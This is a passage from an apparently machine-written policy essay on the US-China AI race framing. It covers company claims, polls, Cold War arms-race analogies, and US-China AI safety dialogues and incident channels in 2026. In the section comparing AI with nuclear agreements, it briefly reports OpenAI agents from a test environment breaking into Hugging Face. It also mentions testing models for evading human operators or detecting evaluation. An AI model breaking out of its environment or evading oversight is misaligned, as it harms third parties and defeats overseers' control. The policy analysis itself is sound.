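Companies also cite competitors when they revise their own promises. In 2018 Google pledged not to use AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, when two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. Abiri describes this as Google moving closer to US security priorities. Google's reason is consistent with its decision, because a promise to avoid weapons work is harder to defend if one thinks that democracies need better weapons than their enemies.

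OpenAI gave a broader reason in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. The company said it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision covers American developers such as xAI as well as Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

Whether an AI company is competing with American or Chinese rivals matters a great deal to lawmakers. Altman's phrase "American competitive pressure" could refer to either. If Congress required the same tests of every American developer, xAI could no longer gain by skipping them, but DeepSeek still could. A company that blames China for its haste should therefore explain why such a rule would not give it most of the time it wants.

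Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, see a similar problem in military AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI developers use a supposed arms race to justify replacing established safety engineering with weaker standards of their own. For nuclear power, engineers estimated the risks, and elected representatives and regulators helped decide how much risk was acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI companies, by contrast, largely choose their own limits. Starr did this work during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so a dangerous rival does not by itself prevent a country from setting strict standards.

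### When the speaker has an interest

The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it and have legitimate concerns. DeepSeek's R1 soon confirmed the warning in Wang's advertisement that Chinese AI was advancing quickly. No comparable evidence has emerged for Altman's 2017 claim that China had a Manhattan Project for AI.

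Lobbyists have an advantage when the facts are hard to check. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison works best for what companies know about their own unreleased models. They know much less about what the Chinese government intends, so a senator would do better to ask a China specialist about that.

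The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has close links to Anthropic. The foundation also paid for work at CSET and the think tank RAND, and Transformer's investigation still names both among the groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy of containing China.

Rivalry can also lead to stricter rules. Axios reporters, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, wrote that Biden's officials privately calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Yet the same administration required AI companies to report basic safety information. Anthropic and OpenAI cited national security when they asked for closer cooperation with the government in their comments on Trump's AI plan. According to Abiri, they wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly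 and to share classified information about threats. Washington also adopted the chip controls, a strict form of regulation, because of China.

Most of these measures protect American AI from foreigners or deny them access to it. A government worried about China has an obvious reason to guard model weights against theft and to test Chinese models for hidden dangers. It has less reason to hold back an American model that its developer does not fully understand, even though China would gain little from the delay if the model turned out to be safe.

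### An experiment on arms-race messages

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether messages about an AI arms race change what Americans want. The survey company YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults and matched them to a final sample of 2,000 that resembled the population in gender, age, race and education, as *Appendix A* to their report explains. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, first told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One randomly chosen group read nothing more. Each of the others read one short news article:

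- a nationalist article, in which a senior security official said America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China;
- an article on the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk;
- an article on the same risk that appealed to common humanity, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking.

All participants then rated how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

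On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.05). Only the article with Musk's warning had a clear effect, which Zhang and Dafoe report as a 27% reduction in agreement with military investment. The nationalist article did not noticeably increase support for investment.

The experiment did not test whether the race framing works on the public, because even the people who read no article had been told that an arms race was beginning. To measure the effect of the framing, researchers would need another group that read about AI without any mention of a race.

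The effect of Musk's warning may also be partly due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 26% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test of significance. Hawking's article described the same risk of war without having the same effect, which is another reason for caution. But the two articles differed in more than the speaker's name, so the difference in their effects could still be real.

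Few later experiments have tested the race framing, which is surprising given how much money companies spend on it. The closest recent work is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. It asked about six military uses of AI that differed in how deadly they were and how much control people kept. People who saw AI as beneficial were much more likely to support these uses. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. Some of them may have wanted their own country to have a dangerous technology first, but this is a guess. The survey did not compare messages about a race.

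### What polls find

Poll results depend heavily on whether the question mentions a trade-off. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how important it was for their country to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of those surveyed, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat, and 22% not too or not at all (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). The top two answers were more common among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and among people aged 65 and over (56%) than those under 30 (26%). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also reports that the public cares strongly about keeping an edge over China.

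Pew did not ask what people would give up for that leadership, but the polling company Change Research made voters choose in April 2026 between stricter AI rules and protecting America's lead over China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose that lead, according to the company's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents.

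These results are compatible. Someone can think that leading matters but safety matters more, just as many people in the 2018 experiment wanted both military investment and cooperation. Politicians can therefore cite one poll to support the race and another to oppose it without misreporting either.

In 2024, TIME had already reported on a poll in which a large majority doubted that America should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China. In March 2026, another poll found guardrails more popular than American technological leadership over China. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors and musicians worried about AI, commissioned the second poll (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Campaign groups are more likely to publish polls that support them, but the results point the same way as Change Research's.

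Many Americans also think their country is behind China in AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% said the United States was, while 18% thought the two were equal and 33% weren't sure. In tests, however, the best American models do better than the best Chinese ones. If voters accept a race mainly because they fear falling behind, some of their support may be based on a mistake. But people who think China is ahead may also see less point in racing. Pew did not ask how views about who is ahead affect support for a race.

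Comparable survey questions from Europe and China are hard to find. In *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Dahlkamp (2026) reported for Politico that people in important US-allied countries increasingly regard China as the leader in AI. Someone who holds that view could still want everyone to slow down.

The Chinese evidence is older and narrower. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the two most prestigious in China. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. These students may one day run Chinese laboratories and ministries, but they are not typical of the Chinese public. People can also be hopeful about a technology without wanting their country to be first.

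## What earlier arms races and rival cooperation show

Altman warned of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and a congressional commission asked for an American one. The original Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany. Critics of the race framing cite it too, because Germany turned out not to be racing, and they make a similar argument about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. Supporters of safety cooperation cite the Cold War hotline, but skeptics note that the Soviet Union made germ weapons after promising not to.

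### The German bomb

Many of the scientists who urged the United States and Britain to build an atomic bomb were refugees from Europe who feared that Hitler would get one first. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before America's own bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as good as American ones and that their government would act on what they knew.

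He was right about the physicists. But just as the Americans moved from research to production, the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to build one either. They carried on with small-scale reactor research.

By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no real progress. It could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, and saw no sign of the industry a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In February the Secretary of War told a few members of Congress that America was probably in a race. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November a scientific mission that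 followed the Allied armies into Europe found that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. The Manhattan Project continued, and in August 1945 the United States used two bombs against Japan, which had none.

According to Wellerstein, only one scientist left Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, because the race was over. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled why others with similar doubts stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this about forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words.

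Nobody in America could know in 1942 what Germany had decided, so the story is a weak argument against starting the project. It is a better argument for deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to stop. Groves thought a German bomb would be so terrible that he could not rule it out, however little evidence there was for it, and anyone who fears a secret Chinese superintelligence project can reason the same way. Aschenbrenner repeats Compton's mistake when he advises assuming that China will recognize the importance of AGI and race for it, because he infers what a rival government will decide from what it could do.

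China today differs from wartime Germany in ways that support both sides of the argument. Its leading companies say they want to build AGI, which makes China a more real rival than Germany was with Heisenberg's small reactor project. But those companies also publish powerful models, which give Americans much better evidence of their rival's progress than Groves had.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production of the missiles had begun. American politicians and generals warned of a "missile gap". *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares an estimate approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to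 have.

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The main forecast of Soviet missile deployment for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had watched the Soviets test their first missile repeatedly and concluded that they would deploy it widely. But its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and each site needed enormous support facilities. In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. As with Germany, the Americans had misjudged what their rival would decide to do, although they were right about its technical ability.

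The armed services' interest in their budgets made the error worse. Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that each service knew the estimates would affect its share of defence spending, and that the most exaggerated ones came from the service that stood to gain most. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. But even the lowest forecast was more than twice the real figure, so self-interest cannot fully explain the error.

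The argument continued despite the lack of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. CIA analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers, who would be hard to overlook. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, a claim that could be disproved only by checking every place where missiles might be.

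Satellites made that possible. According to Bird and Bird, the first fully successful one, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, called the missile gap a hoax. That September a new estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lowered the figure for the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. It also forecast 75 to 125 by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The United States was ahead by 1961 and probably had been since 1959. In the meantime it had begun or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once.

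Europeans had more reason to worry than Americans, who were arguing about a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. The September estimate also included 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe.

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the German bomb and the missile gap, treats both as warnings to people who believe they are in an AI race. The comparison holds for the fear of falling behind and for the danger of relying on forecasters who stand to gain from their forecasts. Khrushchev's boasts also resemble companies' practice of publishing only their best test results. But outsiders can test China's published models, so an error as large as the missile gap is now more likely to concern unreleased models or the Chinese government's intentions.

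Satellite images would also be less conclusive for AI. They can show a data centre, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A developer with enough spare chips can also run hundreds of copies of a new model on the day it is finished, whereas no country could have gone from four launchers to four hundred in a week.

### What the superpowers told each other

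Even at the height of their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent a nuclear war that neither had chosen. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision that June to buy "permissive links" for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands. These locks, later called permissive action links, stop anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. Declassified papers at the National Security Archive show that officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

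The United States later shared nuclear lock technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch could kill Americans, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). The Soviets could learn how such a lock works without learning American codes or warhead designs. RAND partly credits earlier contacts between experts on both sides, and says that a lack of such contacts impeded sharing with China and Pakistan. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. In Stafford and colleagues' model, too, safer technology can lead its owner to take more risks.

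Contacts can also lapse. In about 2016, China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts met there unofficially again in July 2026.

The hotline of 1963 gave the two governments a way to talk in a crisis, and a 1971 agreement specified what they had to tell each other. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), each side had to report:

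- any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war;
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with them, if these could risk war;
- in advance, any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory towards the other country.

These reports could be embarrassing, and a report of an unidentified object might reveal a little about what a radar could detect. But neither side had to disclose how many weapons it had, where they were or how they worked. Each improved its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", and nobody inspected them.

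The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 required even less. Warships had to keep clear of each other, signal their next manoeuvre and refrain from mock attacks, but captains did not have to reveal anything about their weapons. European countries signed similar agreements of their own with the Soviet Union. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that signed one, including Britain, France and Germany.

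A later agreement between Washington and Moscow is more relevant to AI. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) explains that a side that detected harmful interference with its command networks could inform the other. If the other side found that it was the cause, it had to end the interference quickly. Governments could use a similar rule when an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in another.

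It is hard to tell how much these arrangements achieved, because nobody knows how many wars they prevented. In 1987 the two countries added permanent centres for exchanging notifications, whose staff test the line every two hours. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that the centres have proved useful but admit that their contribution is difficult to measure. None of the measures required either side to give up a missile, so although they are a good precedent for reporting AI accidents, they are a poor one for slowing AI development, which would require much larger concessions from both countries.

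The two countries seem to worry about some of the same accidents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It left out international declarations, so officials had mostly written these texts for readers at home and had little reason to impress foreigners. But the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and Washington has since revoked one of the most important, President Biden's executive order on AI.

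Sharing safety technology is harder with AI than with nuclear locks, which don't make the weapons they secure more powerful. RAND points out that many AI safety methods can also make AI more capable. A test of whether a model can help hackers, for instance, can be used to train it to hack. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss incident reporting and risk management. The United States might also learn from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of incident reporting.

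### The treaty the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme, and it then destroyed its stocks. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. Cross (2021) writes that American officials thought the Soviets would never accept inspectors, and that the US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement".

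The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 as it was starting a massive expansion of the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any country has ever had, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote a history of the programme, told Congress that it had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014). Some belonged to the ministries of health and agriculture, and others to Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only.

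Verification failed because the convention provided for no inspections that could have exposed the programme. It also allowed research, so a laboratory working on a dangerous germ was not by itself proof of a violation. Inspections would also have been difficult because a country with a large pharmaceutical industry already has much of the equipment and expertise for biological weapons, as NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes. But governments later accepted inspections in a convention on chemical weapons, even though civilian factories can serve as cover for those too, so the omission in 1972 was partly a political choice.

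This is the best historical evidence for Amodei's condition that any pause must be verifiable. The United States gave up its weapons first, and the Soviet Union built more. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that an American disinformation effort had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty, though it might have encouraged Soviet leaders to suspect the Americans of cheating too.

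A leader's good intentions may not be enough either. Slides by the programme's historians, published by CISSM (2013), list Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin among those who failed to end it. If a president in Washington or Beijing promises to stop a military AI project, the other side will want to know whether the generals have stopped it.

The Soviet Union's violation of the ban on germ weapons did not give it dominance over the United States, which had no such weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months of secret work on AI could be decisive. If so, a violation of an AI agreement would have to be discovered sooner than the Soviet one was.

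### Where the comparisons break down

Like germs, AI models have peaceful and military uses and are easy to copy. But inspectors can count the chips used to train a frontier model and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. A treaty that limited large training runs would therefore be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention. A treaty on what people may do with existing models would be much harder to verify, because the weights fit on a few disks. If training comes to need fewer chips, limits on training will also become harder to verify, as limits on biological weapons already are.

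The nuclear agreements also relied on governments that owned the weapons. If a Soviet missile went astray, the Soviet armed forces could report it to their government. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came from a private company's test environment. Washington can warn Beijing about such an accident only if the company discovers it and tells the US government, so an AI hotline would need domestic reporting rules. Safeguards on open models are also less durable than those on nuclear weapons. A permissive action link stays inside a warhead under military guard, but a user who downloads an open model's weights can train its safeguards away.

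Finally, AI differs from the atomic bomb in being a commercial product. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat ended, even though it had no customers. AI companies have investors who expect a return and more than a billion users, so they would have strong reasons to keep building even if China stopped. Those users also give companies a reason to avoid accidents, and many companies would accept a safety rule more readily if it bound their competitors too.

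## What the United States and China have agreed on AI safety

Since November 2023, the United States and China have endorsed several statements on AI safety. Neither has promised to slow AI development or admit inspectors. The agreements resemble the Cold War hotline more than an arms treaty, and like the hotline, they were made during a period of intense rivalry.

### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

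Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration together with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, and that cooperation was the best way to handle risks that cross borders. They promised to study those risks together and to write national policies, which could differ, but they set no limits on any model. The next day a smaller group, which included the United States but not China, backed government testing of new models before release.

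Two weeks later, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and published separate accounts instead of a joint text. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

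The two countries made more progress at the United Nations, where each supported the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution that year. The American resolution was about safe AI for sustainable development, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries build their own AI.

The most specific agreement of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment in 2022, but China had not. The commitment covers only the decision to launch, so either country may still use AI to analyse radar signals or recommend targets. A president who has six minutes to act on an AI's warning has less control than the wording suggests. Biden and Xi also did not say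 how either country could check that the other was complying.

The idea came from NSCAI, which wanted America to win the contest and so was an unlikely source, given what critics say about the race framing. In 2021 it had urged Washington to make such a commitment and to seek one from China and Russia.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the two countries then agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI.

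The first session took place in New York in September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held it as part of a round of trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in China Central Television's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce.

On 24 September Xi told Trump at the White House that their countries competed in AI but could cooperate even more, and that they should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese account, also reports that Xi asked for human control of AI and joint efforts against its misuse. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*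 (2026) summed up the meeting as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

The two governments then published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares. In the American version, the governments established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents".

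Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers to call it "super intelligence". The White House did not promise to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense, although officials can raise it. The White House also said that Xi had accepted the new name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

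### The exchange due by November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

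Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) includes one sentence on AI in its account of Xi's remarks, in which he asked for closer coordination against safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" as a field for cooperation, after farm products and energy. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship between the two countries.

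The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all of warfare, but it is also vaguer, because even an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is involved in the decision. Xinhua's account contains only the general sentence about human control, so for now the evidence for the broader commitment is Bessent's statement.

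It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The leaders did talk about AI in November, and the White House could count that as the exchange. But a session like the one in New York, with officials working through an agenda, would normally be announced, and Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting does not mention one. Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a comment in the Chinese business publication Caixin, appeared on 24 November, five days after the summit, with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November.

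### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent and He had little time in September and left the details for later. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, cites someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side and lists what the November exchange was supposed to settle. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would also have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if one side fails to report. Berkowitz likewise found it unclear which incidents would qualify.

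The failure to report is the hardest of these to deal with. Suppose an AI agent on Chinese servers breaks into an American power company, and officials in Washington think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Beijing to report 80% of accidents within the hour and to pass off 20% of attacks as accidents. They should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident to 80% if Beijing calls, and lower it to 20% if the hour passes without a call, because silence is evidence of an attack.

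But perhaps Chinese companies hide their mistakes, so that Beijing learns of only half the accidents in time and reports only 40% of all accidents. After an hour without a report, the chance that an incident was an accident is then 43%. American officials who don't know this will still put it at 20%, and may retaliate for an attack that never happened. A channel can therefore do harm if each government expects more from it than the other can deliver. It would help to require companies to report incidents to their own government, and to tell the other side honestly how well those rules work.

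An attacker could also claim "it was an accident", so a call is more convincing if the caller shares information the other side can check, such as which servers the agent is using and how to shut it out.

### Trump, Xi and global rules

Trump and Xi also disagreed in public in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Yet the news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement, and without a text nobody can tell what the guardrails would be.

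Trump can reject global regulation and still accept some agreements with China. A hotline between the two capitals creates no international regulator and imposes no obligations on American companies. His position in November was close to his position in September, when he accepted the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The Trump administration had published its plan for winning the race three days earlier. Li said that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep AI to themselves. The organisation would help countries cooperate on research, give poorer ones better access to AI, and coordinate rules and standards. Limits on frontier models are not central to the proposal.

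Under the American plan, officials were to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that deal with AI, so the United States was never likely to join one based in Shanghai. Each side has some reason to suspect the other, because an organisation that China hosts and helps fund would probably suit Chinese companies, just as rules written by America and its allies would suit theirs. Governments in Africa or South-East Asia may care less about which side benefits than about getting cheap models and the chips to run them.

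Xi also risks little by calling for AI safety. China is behind, so it would lose less from limits on the most advanced models, and Xi looks responsible without having to do anything when he asks for cooperation and Trump refuses. These incentives don't show that he is insincere. China already requires its own companies to register and test their models, which is more than the federal government requires of American companies.

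### "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, doubts that the two countries can currently agree on binding limits. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the two share what they learn. The most important decisions would then be domestic.

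American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer, so they could share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator. China has more experience of regulating AI. Its officials run a system of compulsory registration and testing, backed by technical standards, and have used it to require labels on AI-generated content and impose strict rules on companion chatbots. Safeguards for AI agents are emerging too. Sheehan does not want Washington to copy this system, which began as a way to control information, but he thinks Americans can learn from how it works. He also says it did not dramatically slow Chinese innovation.

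Governments would discuss the sensitive matters in the official dialogue and leave the rest to Track II talks, which are unofficial meetings of experts.

Little of this requires trust. If a Chinese official says that Beijing takes a risk "very seriously", the Americans can probe the claim by asking which tests Chinese labs run and what the labs do when a model detects that it is being tested. Only someone who has worked on the problem can answer in detail. The Americans would learn how well the Chinese understand the risk, and from that and China's interests they could estimate what China is likely to do. Sheehan admits that this is no guarantee. But leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions tend to assume that there are none.

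Such knowledge could give each side the confidence to hold back if the race is a stag hunt, but if it is a prisoner's dilemma, both would race anyway. Safety in parallel works best against accidents that would hurt the country that caused them. Each government has its own reasons to stop a model from helping terrorists at home, but no such reason to pause for six months while the other catches up. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

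Some safety methods also make models more capable. Sheehan proposes sharing a technique when it improves safety much more than capability. If it makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, for example, America should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a scale for measuring either safety or capability. The rule also assumes that developers won't use the extra safety as a reason to take more risks, as states sometimes do in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

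Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not become a bargain in which China offers more safety in return for more chips. In his view, a government that takes precautions only as a concession will take them half-heartedly, and America should walk away if a bargain is all China wants. Bessent and He held their first session within a trade negotiation, where both sides expect to bargain. Both men can also offer concessions on tariffs and export licences, which makes it harder to keep safety separate. But the trade talks put AI on the agenda of two officials whom Trump and Xi listen to, which the Geneva talks never did.

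### What rivals can study together

American and Chinese scientists have worked together on AI throughout the rivalry. The usual measure of this is the number of AI papers with at least one author at an institution in each country. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023*, the number of such papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, and no other pair of countries produced as many. But in 2021 the number rose by only 2.1%, the slowest growth since 2010.

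Several things could explain the slowdown, including the pandemic and the American investigations of scientists with ties to China, so it is weak evidence about the race framing. The figures also cover all of AI, and safety made up about 2% of papers between 2017 and 2022, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. We can learn little about whether rivals can cooperate on safety from joint work on face recognition or translation. Paper counts also leave out what the leading companies learn and never publish.

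Some areas of AI safety research are safer for rivals to work on together than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks of joint research. It could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues consider these risks for four kinds of work: verification, protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do.

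They find verification and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation. Verification researchers study, for instance, how a data centre's operator could prove that it has not trained a model above an agreed size without revealing the model. Both sides would have to understand such a method before they could rely on it, so keeping it secret would defeat its purpose. Protocols are procedures, such as the steps a lab takes before it releases a model, and a rival can learn them without learning how to build the model. Cooperating on evaluations is riskier, because an expert writing a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to know which steps are hard, and the test questions could reveal this to others.

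This analysis of risks has not been tested, because no one has run joint projects on all four topics and recorded what leaked. But it puts verification research first, and that research is the most useful because the lack of verification is the main reason governments give for refusing an AI treaty.

Siddiqui and colleagues studied 44 American and Chinese documents to find which concerns the two countries already share. They read each document in its original language, coded the risks and types of rule it mentioned using a scheme adapted from an archive of AI laws and policies, and compared how often each subject came up in the two countries. The American and Chinese documents overlapped well in their concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems, and in the view that companies, researchers and the public should all have a part in governance.

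The United States and China can use the same term, such as "transparency", with different aims. An American may want an algorithm to be transparent so that a person refused a loan can find out why. Chinese rules also require companies to file details of certain algorithms with the authorities, which helps the state control information. A diplomat would have to find out which kind of transparency the other side meant before proposing a project on it.

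The results of the two studies also differ. Both countries want reliable AI, but a more reliable AI agent is a better product and a better military tool, so each has something to lose by helping the other improve reliability. Research on verification would help a rival much less, but neither government has much use for it until they want an agreement that needs verifying. Incident reporting largely avoids both problems, because China already requires it at home and a report can describe what a model did without explaining how to build one. That may be why it was the first practical measure the two governments agreed on.

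### Does the race framing block cooperation?

Critics say that treating AI as a race makes cooperation on safety harder. If they are right, one would expect the following:

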